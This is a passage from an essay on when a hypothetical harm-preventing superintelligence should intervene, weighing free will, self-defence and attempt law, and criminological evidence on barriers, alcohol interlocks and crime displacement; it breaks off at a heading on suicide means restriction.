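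An interceptor could stay hidden by stepping in only rarely, but it would then have to let many victims die. If it stepped in more often, it would have to deceive people on a huge scale. To keep Stalin ignorant of his playpen, God would have to show him convincing prisoners and convincing graves. In *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, Swinburne considers a similar world, where people show compassion to robots that only seem to suffer, and says that God could not create it without violating a principle of honesty. A superintelligence would be similarly dishonest if it staged a funeral so that Daniel went on believing he had killed his brother.

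If the interceptor is open about what it does, Daniel has less moral freedom. Mawson considers the suggestion that a driver is less free to run a red light with a policeman in the passenger seat than when he thinks he is alone. The policeman makes running the light less attractive, but the driver can still do it. Mawson points out that libertarians about free will, who think that nothing outside a person ever settles his free choices, must accept that someone could run the light however strongly he expected punishment. But if no gun will fire at a person, Daniel can't shoot his brother, however wicked or determined he is.

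In that case, leaving Daniel at liberty until Friday doesn't give him the opportunity that Smilansky wanted to protect, because by Monday he already knows that he can't shoot his brother. As Lewis notes, people are free to stand or walk but not to fly, and few would say this makes them less moral. Daniel would still have his home, his job and the choice of whether to make peace with his brother. Those seem much better reasons to leave him at liberty than the chance to decide against a murder he couldn't commit.

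### Frankfurt's intervener

An interceptor that waits in the background resembles a character in Harry Frankfurt's influential article on free will, *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Frankfurt was attacking the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if he could have done otherwise. In his example, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones were going to decide against the action, Black would make him decide in favour of it, perhaps by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do it, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt thought Jones was responsible for what he did even though Black had made sure he couldn't do otherwise.

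In Frankfurt's example, Jones's action succeeds, but he can't reach a different decision because Black would step in beforehand and change it. The interceptor acts after Daniel has decided and changes only the result. Daniel can therefore decide either way, but he fails if he decides to kill. Because he could have decided not to shoot his brother, he is responsible for trying, even if Frankfurt was wrong that people can be responsible when they couldn't have done otherwise.

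That is fortunate, since philosophers still dispute Frankfurt's argument. One objection concerns how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, something has already determined it, and many of Frankfurt's opponents think a determined decision can't be free. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones can still decide otherwise. Another objection is that Jones keeps a "flicker of freedom", because he could at least have begun to decide differently and so forced Black to act. Lockie (2014), in *Three Recent Frankfurt Cases*, says that some combination of these and related replies is widely accepted, and he rejects three newer cases designed to overcome them.

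Frankfurt's reasoning is more useful if Daniel doesn't fire. Suppose he points the gun on Friday, believing that it works, then thinks of their mother and lowers it. His brother would have survived even if Daniel had fired. But the interceptor did nothing, just as Black did nothing, and the brother is unhurt because Daniel stopped. Daniel seems to deserve credit for sparing him. Lewis may be right that less depends on Daniel's choice when a backup is in place, but the choice can still explain what happened.

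### How a superintelligence differs from God

Ekstrom agrees with Sterba that God's existence is incompatible with all the evil in the world, but she doubts that a perfect being would wait until the last moment to prevent harm. A state has to deal with people as they are, but God decides what they will be like. She asks why God would create people who plan torture and begin to carry it out, and then stop them, instead of creating people with different psychologies. She thinks that people could have friendship, love and knowledge without the kind of free will that libertarians describe. Leon similarly suggests that God could have made people who find evil repulsive, as God is supposed to.

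A superintelligence would be in the state's position. It didn't create Daniel, and by Monday he is an adult who has a gun and holds a grudge. Ekstrom's question therefore gives it no reason to act early unless it could remake him, which it might be able to do by altering his brain so that the idea of killing his brother disgusted him. That would make it much more like Frankfurt's Black than like someone who jams a gun. Lewis mentions Bishop's concern that if God constantly managed people's choices, their relationship with him would lack the value of autonomous love, and invites readers to imagine one person managing another that way. Some philosophers would add that Daniel is already unfree if he has a master able to do this to him, even one that never does.

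Swinburne's justification for God is even harder to apply to a superintelligence. He thinks benefactors such as parents and the state may impose some suffering on the people they benefit, if the benefits outweigh it and it is the only way to make some comparable good possible. He thinks God may impose far more, because God has given people far more and can compensate them after death. A superintelligence did not give Daniel's brother his life and couldn't compensate him for losing it. Even if Swinburne is right about God, his argument doesn't justify a superintelligence in letting the brother die to make Daniel's freedom more serious.

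Limited power can also force an interceptor to act sooner. Sterba notes that human rescuers may be able to save five people from assault only by leaving two others, farther away, without help, and that an all-powerful God would never face such a choice. A superintelligence might face one. If it could block only one of two attacks due on Friday evening, it might have to take away one attacker's gun on Tuesday to protect both victims.

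Finally, Sterba's God can wait until the torturer reaches for his instruments without putting the victim at risk of torture, because God's intervention can't fail. Sterba therefore doesn't have to say how much risk a victim should bear for the sake of a wrongdoer's freedom. A superintelligence's last-moment intervention might fail, so waiting until Friday could put Daniel's brother at greater risk than detaining Daniel would.

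## When law and ethics allow action before an attack

Criminal law has long had to decide how much risk a potential victim must bear while the other person might still stop. Its rules are based on the assumption that defenders and police are about as slow as attackers. Some exist only because of that slowness, so they would give an interceptor that could safely wait until the trigger moved little justification for acting early.

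### The conditions for self-defence

Force used to defend oneself or another person must usually meet three conditions. It must be necessary, meaning that nothing less harmful would stop the attack. It must be proportionate, meaning that the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. And the attack must be imminent. In *Self-Defense and Imminence*, Steinhoff (2015) uses the example of a thief to separate necessity from proportionality. Killing her is unnecessary if knocking her out would stop her just as safely. If only killing her would work, the question is whether killing is proportionate to preventing a theft.

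Most American states allow self-defense only when force is necessary and the attack is imminent, according to Allhoff's *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019). The Model Penal Code, which many states have drawn on, is looser. It requires the defender to believe that force is "immediately necessary" against an attack "on the present occasion". Its drafters had in mind an attacker who is leaving to fetch his friends. The defender may disable him before he goes, even though the attack will start only when the friends arrive.

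### Robinson's principle and its converse

In *Targeted Killing and the Imminence Requirement*, Christopher compares an imminence rule to the gunfight in a Western, where the good man must let the bad man reach for his gun first. The good man still wins in films, but Christopher argues that a real defender who gives an attacker that head start can protect himself only if he is substantially faster, and attackers seldom choose such victims. The rule therefore gives everyone else a right of self-defence that comes too late to be useful.

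The legal scholar Paul Robinson proposed a principle that removes this handicap. If a victim who waits until the last moment couldn't avoid the harm, he may act "as early as is required to defend himself effectively". *Defending Imminence* (Ferzan, 2004) discusses Robinson's example of a kidnapper who tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. The kidnapper brings food each morning, which gives the captive a chance to kill him and escape. Robinson thinks the captive need not wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife.

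This reasoning also suggests that a defender who can safely wait longer must do so. The captive may strike early because his defence would otherwise fail. If he can still defend himself later, he loses that justification, and striking early may do needless harm because the kidnapper might still change his mind. Robinson acknowledges that waiting could therefore save both lives, but he worries that it would endanger the captive, since the kidnapper might decide to kill him a day sooner. An interceptor that could stop the knife whenever it moved would remove that risk, although the captive might still be entitled to use force to end the kidnapping itself.

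Under this principle, how early someone may stop Daniel depends on who is protecting his brother. Police three minutes away can't stop a shot once Daniel raises the gun, so they may have to act while he is driving across town. An interceptor that can reliably jam the gun could still stop the shot at that point, so it would have to let him drive.

The law does not always enforce the converse. Allhoff points out that many American states let people stand their ground against an attacker when they could safely retreat, and nearly all allow it at home. Florida's statute would protect a taxi driver who shot a man coming at him with a knife, even if he could have driven away. One justification is that an innocent person should not have to run. This applies to Daniel's brother, who need not leave his house on Friday to make the interceptor's job easier. It gives the interceptor no reason to act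 sooner, because the interceptor doesn't have to leave anywhere if it waits.

### Whether imminence matters in itself

Allhoff thinks imminence matters only as evidence of necessity. Distant threats leave time to flee, get help from the police or let the attacker reconsider, so force against them is usually unnecessary. Where it is necessary, he would allow it. He imagines two astronauts, Carl and Denise, who have each vowed to kill the other. Carl is outside the space station on a tether, and Denise is about to unhook it. Carl would drift away and die two days later, when his life support ran out. Allhoff thinks Carl is permitted to shoot her even though his death is not imminent.

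Steinhoff argues that Carl does face an imminent attack. In his view, the attack must be imminent, but the harm can come much later, as with a painless ray gun that kills its victim ten years after someone fires it. If he is right, the astronaut case doesn't show that necessity can justify force without imminence.

Ferzan uses a hypothetical case to separate necessity from imminence. B is having an affair with the wife of his friend A, who is jealous, always armed and much faster at drawing a gun. B reasonably believes that A will kill him on finding out, and that by then he won't be able to defend himself. Ferzan argues that necessity alone doesn't entitle B to shoot A today, while A still likes him and intends no harm. In her view, self-defence is a response to aggression, and the imminence requirement picks out the conduct that makes someone an aggressor. Without that requirement, she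 argues, self-defence would be hard to distinguish from other desperate acts of self-preservation, such as that of Dudley and Stephens, shipwrecked sailors who killed and ate a cabin boy who had threatened nobody.

Allhoff replies that B could nearly always move away or get police protection. If B had no alternative, Allhoff would let him shoot, because Allhoff finds it implausible that B must sit and wait to be killed.

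On Monday, Daniel is in much the same position as A, since he may not yet have thought of killing anyone. Ferzan would rule out defensive force against him however slow the defender is, while Allhoff would rule it out only if somebody could still stop him later. A fast interceptor makes this disagreement less important, because it would rarely need to act before there was any aggression.

Many challenges to the imminence rule have come from cases of battered spouses who could not win a direct confrontation. Judy Norman's husband had abused her for about twenty years, burning her and forcing her into prostitution. Police came to the house, but she was too afraid to file a complaint, and the abuse continued. Later, while he was asleep, she took her grandchild out of the house, came back with a pistol and shot him. In 1989 the North Carolina Supreme Court ruled that she was not entitled to have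 the jury consider self-defence, because her husband posed no imminent threat.

Allhoff notes that if the court thought Norman could have left, it could have reached the same result by finding the killing unnecessary, but he is unsure that her self-defense claim should have failed. Ferzan defends the imminence rule but still thinks Norman used deadly force properly, because she sees Norman as effectively a hostage whose captivity was aggression already under way. An interceptor that stopped every blow would have removed much of Norman's need to kill her husband in his sleep, but one that waited for an attempt on her life would have left her a captive.

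Steinhoff gives imminence a different role. He thinks that once an attack is imminent, the defender need not accept any extra risk for a culpable attacker's benefit. Suppose shooting the attacker makes the defender practically certain to survive, while using a taser gives him a 99% chance. If everyone had to use the taser, one innocent person would die in every hundred such attacks, so Steinhoff would let the defender shoot. Before an attack is imminent, he would apply a stricter standard based on a German legal defence called "justifying defensive emergency", which gives more weight to the interests of the person posing the threat.

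Steinhoff's view has an awkward consequence for last-moment interception. In the earlier example, the late block also worked 99% of the time. If shooting Daniel as he took aim would raise that rate closer to 100%, Steinhoff's rule would seem to allow it, and Daniel would have been better off spending the week in a cell. Waiting is good for Daniel only if the interceptor then uses a gentle block.

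### Necessity under uncertainty

Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, rejects an absolute preference for the defender. Suppose a man can stop an attacker by disarming her, which would break a rib, or by shooting her dead. If disarming her works half the time and shooting her works 90% of the time, requiring him to disarm her would ignore a large difference in his safety. If the figures were 85% and 90%, letting him kill her for the extra five percentage points would give her life hardly any weight.

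Lazar therefore argues that a more harmful option is necessary only if the extra protection it gives the victims justifies the extra harm it risks. Harm to an attacker counts, but less than harm to a bystander. The comparison depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from the evidence available to the defender.

In the earlier figures, detention stopped an attempt with probability 0.999 and the late block with probability 0.99. If there is a 10% chance that Daniel will try to kill his brother, detaining him instead of relying on the late block lowers the brother's risk of death by 0.1 × 0.009, or about one in 1,100. For police with no late block, detention lowers it by 0.1 × 0.999, or about one in ten. Lazar's test is whether the reduction is worth several days of Daniel's liberty, so the police have a much stronger case for detention than someone who could still use the late block.

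Knowing more can also make the necessity requirement harder to meet. In another of Lazar's examples, a man shoots an attacker because he doesn't know that a hidden button under his desk would raise an impenetrable barrier. His ignorance makes the shooting necessary in the sense that matters for judging him. Lazar thinks in almost every real case of defensive killing, the defender could have stopped the attacker without killing her if he had known how. A superintelligence might well know how, in which case it could hardly ever claim that killing was necessary.

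### The *Caroline* and the closing window

States have the same argument about when they may strike first. In 1837 British forces seized and burned the *Caroline*, an American ship helping rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote in an 1841 letter that, to justify the attack, Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers still treat this as the classic standard for self-defence before an attack. The United Nations Charter of 1945 is stricter if read literally, because it preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

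In 2003, the legal scholar Michael Schmitt proposed a more permissive standard, the "last window of opportunity". It lets a state strike first when an enemy is able to attack, intends to attack, and will soon be impossible to defend against effectively. Schmitt defends the standard in Articles of War's *Interpreting the Law of Self-Defense* (2025), but concedes that it reinterprets the older right. He says a strike is preventive and unlawful if any of the three elements is missing.

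This is close to Robinson's principle applied to states. In *Just Strike*, Huntsman (2018) similarly advises commanders to judge imminence by when they must decide rather than by when the enemy's attack will land. That deadline resembles the interceptor's last safe moment, and it comes earlier for a country with slow defences than for one that can shoot down missiles in flight.

Thomas Oakley, a retired military lawyer, argues in *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (Articles of War, 2026) that the last chance to stop an attack can pass before the attack is imminent. For example, an enemy might be building weapons that would soon make it too dangerous to attack, even if it had no plans to use them this year. Oakley reads the *Caroline* standard as a three-part test of necessity. The enemy must have threatened or committed an armed attack or something equivalent, alternatives to force must have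 failed or be impracticable, and competent intelligence must show that force is needed now. He says that "preventive self-defense" can have legal weight under this test, although Schmitt treats purely preventive force as unlawful.

Critics fear this slide towards preventive war. Opinio Juris' *The "Last Window of Opportunity" Test Is Not the Law* (2025) counts at most four states that have endorsed the standard, against the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which has rejected any such expansion of self-defence. It also criticizes a change in how Schmitt applied the standard. In 2022 he wrote that the enemy must have the capability to attack. After Israel struck Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, he accepted that the likelihood of acquiring a nuclear weapon in the near term could be enough. Nobody has settled whether "near term" means a week, a month or a year, so a government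 could stretch the term to justify a war it already wanted. A government acting in good faith could also misjudge its enemy's intentions.

The objection is strong, particularly when two rivals fear each other. If each is allowed to attack because it will be weaker next year, a war can begin with both sides claiming self-defence. Neyman's proposed superintelligence, which would destroy an invading army's weapons once the invasion began, would have much less reason to strike early. Its window would stay open while the army was training. It could claim that the window was closing only if the country were building something that even a superintelligence might not be able to stop later.

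### When preparation becomes an attempt

The law of attempts determines when someone has committed a crime before doing the intended harm. As Steinhoff points out, it deals with punishment, not prevention. It still affects what police can do, because they usually can't hold someone for long unless they suspect a crime. Courts and legislators have differed on when an attempt begins.

The last-act test, associated with the English case *R v Eagleton* (1855), sets the latest point at which preparation becomes a criminal attempt. A baker who had contracted to supply bread to the poor delivered underweight loaves, then handed in the vouchers that entitled him to payment. The court upheld his conviction for attempting to obtain money by false pretences because he had nothing left to do before being paid.

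Courts applying the dangerous-proximity test consider how close the person came to completing the crime. In *People v Rizzo* (1927), four men drove around New York looking for a payroll messenger they planned to rob, and police arrested them before they found him. New York's highest court held that they had not committed attempted robbery because they had not come near enough to their victim.

Under English law, a person can now be convicted of an attempt only if their acts were more than "merely preparatory". In *R v Jones* (1990), a man got into his rival's car and pointed a loaded, sawn-off shotgun at him. His lawyers argued that this was not attempted murder because he still had to release the safety catch, put his finger on the trigger and pull it, but the court upheld his conviction.

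The Model Penal Code sets an even earlier threshold, requiring only a substantial step that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. Its examples include lying in wait for the victim and scouting the place where the crime is planned.

Suppose Daniel watches his brother's house on Thursday to learn when his brother comes home. On Friday Daniel loads a gun, drives over, confronts his brother, takes aim and fires.

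| Test | When Daniel first commits attempted murder | What that means for police |
|---|---|---|
| Last act | When he pulls the trigger | Too late to save his brother |
| Dangerous proximity | Probably when he confronts his brother with the loaded gun | Useful only if officers are already there |
| More than merely preparatory | At the latest when he takes aim, and perhaps slightly earlier | Useful only if officers are already there |
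| Substantial step | Possibly on Thursday, and more clearly during Friday's drive | Time to stop his car |

On Monday he has done nothing, so he is not guilty under any test. Even under the substantial-step test, prosecutors would need good evidence of why he was watching the house on Thursday, because he could have had an innocent reason to wait for his brother. Police may have other powers. In England, they can arrest someone who is about to commit an offence, and carrying a loaded gun across town is often a crime in itself.

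### Abandoning the attempt

If criminal liability begins early, it applies to some people who would have stopped. Ferzan explains that liability begins later under the common law, which leaves them a chance to give up the plan. The Model Penal Code imposes liability early but provides a defence for anyone who abandons the crime completely and voluntarily. The defence does not cover a person who merely postpones the crime, switches to another victim, or stops because the police have arrived.

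If Daniel aims at his brother, thinks of their mother and lowers the gun, he is innocent of attempted murder under the last-act test because he never pulled the trigger. Under the Model Penal Code, he has committed an attempt but can use the abandonment defence. English law has no such defence, so on the reasoning in *Jones* he is probably guilty, although a judge could consider his change of heart in sentencing. In any of these systems, he may have committed a lesser crime by threatening his brother.

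If police arrest Daniel during the drive, he can hardly claim that he abandoned the plan, because they interrupted it. If an interceptor waits until Daniel can no longer call off the attack, he has until then to abandon it and keep that defence. If he pulls the trigger and the gun jams, he has committed attempted murder under every test in the table, and he can't escape conviction by saying that he gave up when it failed to fire.

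### Which rules would bind a fast interceptor

Robinson's permission to strike early and the last-window standard both apply only when waiting would leave the defender unable to respond. Neither would justify early action by an interceptor that could block the attack just as well later. The substantial-step test is also partly a response to slow intervention, since one reason to make scouting or lying in wait a crime is to let police step in before anyone is hurt. A fast interceptor could protect Daniel's brother under the last-act test and could meet a stricter standard of self-defence than imminence. Christopher suggests that the law lets people respond to imminent attacks only because a response to an actual attack would usually come too late.

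The imminence rule also compensates for how poorly people predict each other. Joshua Dressler, another legal scholar, defends it by arguing that people can choose freely and are much harder to predict than tornadoes. He thinks the risk of error almost disappears once an attack is imminent. Christopher replies that even a man pulling a trigger might be holding a toy gun or be about to stop. A superintelligence with excellent predictions would need this safeguard less, so it would need reasons beyond Dressler's argument to justify waiting.

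Other limits apply however fast the interceptor is and however much it knows. Force must still be necessary and proportionate. If Ferzan is right, defensive force is also wrong against a person who has not begun any aggression, even if the prediction about him is correct. Detaining Daniel on Monday would then need some justification other than defence, such as the one for quarantine. The reason for allowing abandonment also still applies, because a man who freely stops before hurting anyone seems to deserve different treatment from one who fires, even if the interceptor could easily have stopped him.

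George Fletcher, whose view Christopher also discusses, adds that defensive force should respond to a threat the community can see. On Friday, witnesses or a camera could confirm that Daniel aimed a gun at his brother. On Monday, the only evidence might be a calculation inside the interceptor. His neighbours would have to take it on trust, and the interceptor's ability to think a million times faster than Daniel would not help them check it.

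## Evidence from crime prevention that changes situations

Criminologists study standing barriers, such as the lock on the brother's front door, as part of situational crime prevention. For decades they have measured what people do when an obstacle stops one crime but leaves them free to try another, as Daniel would be after his gun failed.

### Changing the setting instead of the offender

The approach grew out of British government research in the 1960s and 1970s on how to reform young offenders. Whether a boy ran away or reoffended while living in a training school seemed to depend more on how the school was run than on his personality or background. The criminologist Ronald Clarke and others reasoned that everyday crime might work the same way, so people could reduce it by changing places and objects instead of offenders.

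Clarke's *Situational Crime Prevention* (1997) describes measures that each target one narrow kind of crime and make it harder to commit, riskier, less rewarding or harder to excuse. By 2003 the list of techniques had grown to 25 and included a fifth aim, reducing provocation, according to the College of Policing's *Focusing on specific settings to prevent crime*.

| Aim | Example | When the offender meets it |
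|---|---|---|
| More effort | Screens on London post office counters cut robberies by an estimated 40% | On reaching the counter |
| More risk | Obscene and annoying calls fell by about 25% after New Jersey introduced caller ID | Before dialling |
| Less reward | A mine cast its silver into 400-pound cubes, too heavy for stagecoach robbers to carry off | After stopping the coach |
| Less provocation | Football grounds put rival fans in separate enclosures | Before a fight starts |
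| Fewer excuses | Shops put up signs saying that shoplifting is stealing | While deciding whether to steal |

Most of these are standing barriers that work mainly by deterring people. A robber who sees the screen and goes home has given up well before any final act. Only a few measures resemble last-moment interception, such as some New York parking meters that rejected fake coins as drivers inserted them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* also lists "smart" guns, which fire only for an authorised user. If Daniel's gun were a smart gun, he could still fire it, although a thief who stole it could not.

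Clarke thinks the approach applies to crimes of rage as well as theft. He points out that the availability of handguns has an important influence on murder rates, and argues that even very angry people give some weight to risk and difficulty. But most of the successes he describes involve theft, robbery, vandalism and fraud.

### The alcohol interlock

The alcohol interlock, a breath tester wired into a car's ignition, is probably the closest existing device to a last-moment block. If the driver's breath contains too much alcohol, the engine won't start. Courts and licensing authorities require interlocks mostly for people who have already driven drunk. These drivers keep their cars and can go wherever they like as long as they are sober.

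The interlock also requires new breath samples during the journey, in case the driver starts drinking after setting off. *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* explains that cutting the engine on a motorway would be dangerous, so the device first gives the driver time to find a safe place to stop.

An interlock acts earlier than an ideal interceptor would, preventing the whole journey even though most drunk journeys presumably end without a crash. American interlocks also leave a wide safety margin, typically blocking drivers at a blood alcohol level of 0.02%, a quarter of the level at which driving is illegal in every state. A superintelligence that could take over the steering a second before a collision would not need to stop so many harmless journeys.

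The best evidence on interlocks comes from a randomised trial in Maryland, published in 1999 and described in *An Evaluation of an Expansion of the Use of Ignition Interlock Devices* (Hedin, Raphael and Shem-Tov, 2024). Nearly 1,400 people with several drink-driving convictions had persuaded a medical board that they were fit to drive again. The researchers assigned about half of them to have an interlock for a year. The others had to check in with a probation officer and promise not to drink before driving.

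| Period | Interlock group who reoffended | Control group who reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| First year, with the interlock | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| Second year, among those with no offence in the first | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| Both years together | 5.9% | 9.1% |

The interlock cut reoffending by 64% in the first year. In the second year, when most of the devices had come off, the groups did not differ significantly. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* (Voas, 2014) reports the same pattern across more studies. Two reviews that combined many studies also found a reduction of about 64% while the device is fitted, and all but one of the evaluations found no benefit after removal.

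This result is fairly encouraging for last-moment interception, though people often find it disappointing because it suggests that the interlock doesn't teach anyone to stop driving drunk. If the device had only postponed offences, the gap between the interlock and control groups would have closed by the end of the second year. The gap was 4.3 percentage points after one year and still 3.2 points after two, so most of the offences prevented in the first year did not simply happen in the second.

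The effect across everyone arrested for drink-driving is much smaller. Hedin and colleagues studied a California law that took effect in 2019. Interlock installation rose in 54 counties but fell in the four where a stricter pilot scheme had just ended, which let them compare changes in reoffending between the two groups. They estimate that installing an interlock reduced new drink-driving arrests by 16.9% and crashes by 25.9% over the two years after the original arrest. But only about 15% of arrests led to an installation, so repeat arrests among everyone arrested fell by about 2.5%.

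Some earlier California studies found that drivers with interlocks had more crashes overall, perhaps because they were driving, and could still crash while sober, instead of serving a licence suspension.

Drivers can also avoid the interlock by using another car. In a New Mexico sample that Voas describes, 76% of the interlock users whom police rearrested for drunk driving were driving a vehicle without one.

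### Whether blocked crimes happen elsewhere

Switching cars is an example of displacement, in which a blocked harm shifts to another place, time, target or method. *Situational crime prevention* (Clarke, 1980) describes a common belief that physical obstacles only suppress an impulse, which then comes out on another occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. If that were always true, jamming Daniel's gun would achieve very little.

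Researchers usually test for displacement by counting crimes before and after a measure begins, in the protected area, in the streets around it and in a comparison area farther away. They can then calculate a weighted displacement quotient:

WDQ = (N₁/C₁ − N₀/C₀) / (T₁/C₁ − T₀/C₀)

Here T, N and C are the numbers of crimes in the protected (treated), nearby and comparison areas, and 0 and 1 mean before and after. Suppose burglaries fall from 200 to 120 in the protected area, rise from 300 to 320 nearby, and stay at 1,000 in the comparison area. The quotient is 0.02 / −0.08, or −0.25, which suggests that a quarter of the prevented burglaries moved nearby. A quotient below −1 would mean the measure did more harm than good. A positive quotient means crime fell nearby too, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

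Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures, with 574 observations of whether crime had shifted or benefits had spread. They found displacement in 26% of the observations and a spread of benefits in 27%. In the only 13 studies for which they could calculate the size of the effect, displacement was on average smaller than the original gain. Telep and colleagues (2014) reviewed police operations covering larger areas and found no significant displacement overall.

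CREST, a British research centre on security threats, reported a less favourable count in its review of studies published up to March 2021. It found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it, and a spread of benefits in 30 of 33. The two reviews conflict less than they seem to, because Guerette and Bowers counted individual observations, averaging five or six per evaluation, whereas CREST counted a study if it found any displacement. CREST's figure of 30 out of 33 may also be too high, since researchers might be more likely to report on a spread of benefits when they have noticed one.

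Neither count could include all displaced crime. Clarke gives the example of airport baggage screening, which helped to cut hijackings from about 70 a year to about 15. Some would-be hijackers may have turned to car bombs or kidnapping, and a few extra attacks spread over many countries would be very hard to detect. Researchers have also looked mainly for crime that moves to another place. Only 5% of the studies Guerette and Bowers reviewed checked whether it moved to another time.

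Many people seem to give up when an easy opportunity disappears. When West Germany began to enforce its motorcycle helmet law in the 1980s, a thief without a helmet became easy to spot. Motorcycle thefts fell by more than 100,000 between 1980 and 1986. Car thefts rose by only a few thousand, and bicycle thefts were lower in 1986 than in 1980. In a 1984 study by the criminologists Bennett and Wright, only 43% of the burglars interviewed said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day.

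Determined offenders are more adaptable. After the New York subway bulletproofed its token booths, some attackers set fire to the booths with petrol. Offenders can also learn to defeat a barrier if they have something to practise on. Germany required steering locks on every car in the 1960s, and car theft fell and stayed down. Britain required them only on new cars, so thieves moved to older ones. Clarke suggests that this gave British thieves time to work out how to break the locks and teach beginners.

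Daniel's motive makes some kinds of displacement unlikely. The obscene callers in New Jersey often called particular women they knew, which may be why there was little sign that calls rose in areas without caller ID. Daniel has no reason to shoot somebody else's brother. But he could well try again next week, or try with a knife, and most displacement studies offer little evidence on either.

### When the intention survives

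A jammed gun leaves Daniel as angry as he was before, and possibly angrier. If he tries again, the interceptor has to succeed again. Let f be the chance that the block fails on any one attempt, and r the chance that Daniel tries again after each failure. If both stay the same from one attempt to the next, the chance that he eventually kills his brother is

P = f / (1 − r(1 − f))

The next table uses the earlier figure of a block that fails one time in a hundred.

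| Chance that Daniel tries again after each failure | Chance that he eventually kills his brother |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 43%, as with the burglars | 1.7% |
| 90% | 9.2% |
| 99% | 50% |

A block that is good enough for someone easily discouraged can therefore be far too weak for someone obsessed. The real risk could be even higher if Daniel learned from each failure. The Police Foundation's *Modes of prevention* compares offenders and crime preventers to predators and prey, each constantly adapting to the other.

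Detention has a similar weakness, however. If the interceptor releases Daniel on Saturday and he still wants to kill his brother, it has to decide again what to do. If it instead waits and blocks an attempt, it doesn't have to keep waiting for the next one. Once Daniel has pulled the trigger, the interceptor has far better evidence about him than any prediction could provide, and a court can convict him of attempted murder. The interceptor has to block the first attempt without that evidence, but police or a prison can help it prevent later ones.

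Interlock programmes already use failed attempts in this way. Voas reports that drivers whose interlocks often stop them from starting the car are more likely to reoffend once the device is removed. Thirty-three states and the District of Columbia require drivers to go a certain number of days without a violation before removal, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Study finds ignition interlock compliance-based removal laws help reduce drunk driving*.

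Florida went further in 2008 by requiring alcohol treatment for drivers with three or more interlock violations. The US public health agency CDC worked with researchers to compare 640 treated drivers with 806 similar drivers not required to have treatment. The treated drivers had a 32% lower rate of rearrest after their interlocks came off. IIHS's *Requiring treatment for interlock violators reduces re-arrest rates* adds that the comparison drivers had only one or two violations. The treated drivers had therefore probably started out at higher risk, which makes the result more impressive. But the study did not assign drivers to treatment at random, and the researchers had no records of who had completed it.

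The Florida result supports combining a late block with something that changes what the person wants. The treatment was compulsory, so it restricted the drivers as well as supporting them, but it was a response to what they had actually done.

### Treating everyone as a suspect

Some people object that barriers treat every passer-by as a potential criminal. Philosophers and criminologists have debated the ethics of such measures, including in Duff and Marshall's *Benefits, Burdens and Responsibilities* (2000). *The Ethics of Situational Crime Prevention* discusses whether these measures unduly limit people's movement or subject their everyday activities to intrusive scrutiny.

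One reply is that locking a door accuses nobody, because the lock applies equally to everyone and its owner doesn't have to judge who might be a burglar. Clarke acknowledges that his approach assumes anyone might give in to temptation, and that critics find this cynical. He still thinks this assumption is fairer than blaming crime on a small group of bad people, which makes it easier to scapegoat them and justify treating them harshly.

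The reply works well for locks because they put little burden on honest people and collect no information. It works less well for an interlock in every car, which would make sober drivers prove they were sober before every trip. Some would find that insulting, even though the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has estimated that alcohol detection in all vehicles could prevent nearly 12,000 deaths a year in the United States. An interceptor that jams a gun only when someone fires it at a person would burden honest people even less than a lock does. But it would have to monitor them to detect when to act, so the objection applies more to the monitoring than to the jamming.

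Critics also complain that situational measures treat symptoms and divert attention from causes such as unemployment, discrimination and bad schools. Clarke replies that opportunities need attention in their own right, and that nobody knows how to make some of the social changes his critics want, such as getting parents to love their children more. In Daniel's case, jamming the gun doesn't resolve the quarrel, and his brother may live in fear even if he is safe. The interceptor could also offer mediation. But once killings stop, other people may lose interest in why anyone wanted to commit them.

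### What carries over to a superintelligence

The evidence about how people respond to obstacles should largely apply to a superintelligence's efforts to prevent harm, because it would be dealing with the same people. Many will give up after a failure, and a harm prevented this year won't necessarily happen next year. The evidence for this is much stronger for car thieves and drunk drivers than for a man who has spent a week planning to kill his brother.

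The workarounds that weaken existing barriers may matter less for a superintelligence. A drunk driver can borrow a car without an interlock, and a British thief could look for an older car without a steering lock, because these protections covered only some vehicles. Germany required steering locks on all cars, and a superintelligence might likewise protect against every gun, knife and car at once. If it covered only guns, the evidence on displacement would apply in full.

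Measured reductions in crime are a poor guide to what last-moment interception would achieve, because visible barriers discourage people from trying at all. Thieves kept stealing car radios that were useless without a security code, partly because they couldn't tell which radios needed one. Manufacturers solved this by adding a blinking light. Similarly, a hidden interceptor would have to block many attempts that a known one would deter. But a known one would leave Daniel less room for a real choice between good and evil.

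The spread of benefits may not carry over either, because it often depends on offenders overestimating the protection. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 13* describes a British university that put up a security camera overlooking three of its four car parks. Thefts and vandalism fell from 138 to 65 in a year, and they fell just as much in the car park the camera didn't cover. Such effects can fade as people learn the actual risk of being caught. Drunk driving in Britain dropped sharply after police began using breathalysers, then started to rise again when drivers realised that the police seldom stopped anyone. If a superintelligence published an exact list of the acts it would block, people would have little reason to think that it also blocked others.

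## Evidence from limiting access to means of suicide

Someone who tries to end their life usually has a much stronger motive than a thief who wants a car radio, so suicide prevention is a harder test of whether people try again after something stops them. A barrier on a bridge stops a person very late and leaves them free to go home or look for another way, as Daniel would be after his gun failed. Most of the measures researchers have studied are barriers that are always in place, but the studies still show what people do after being stopped.

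### Gas and pesticides

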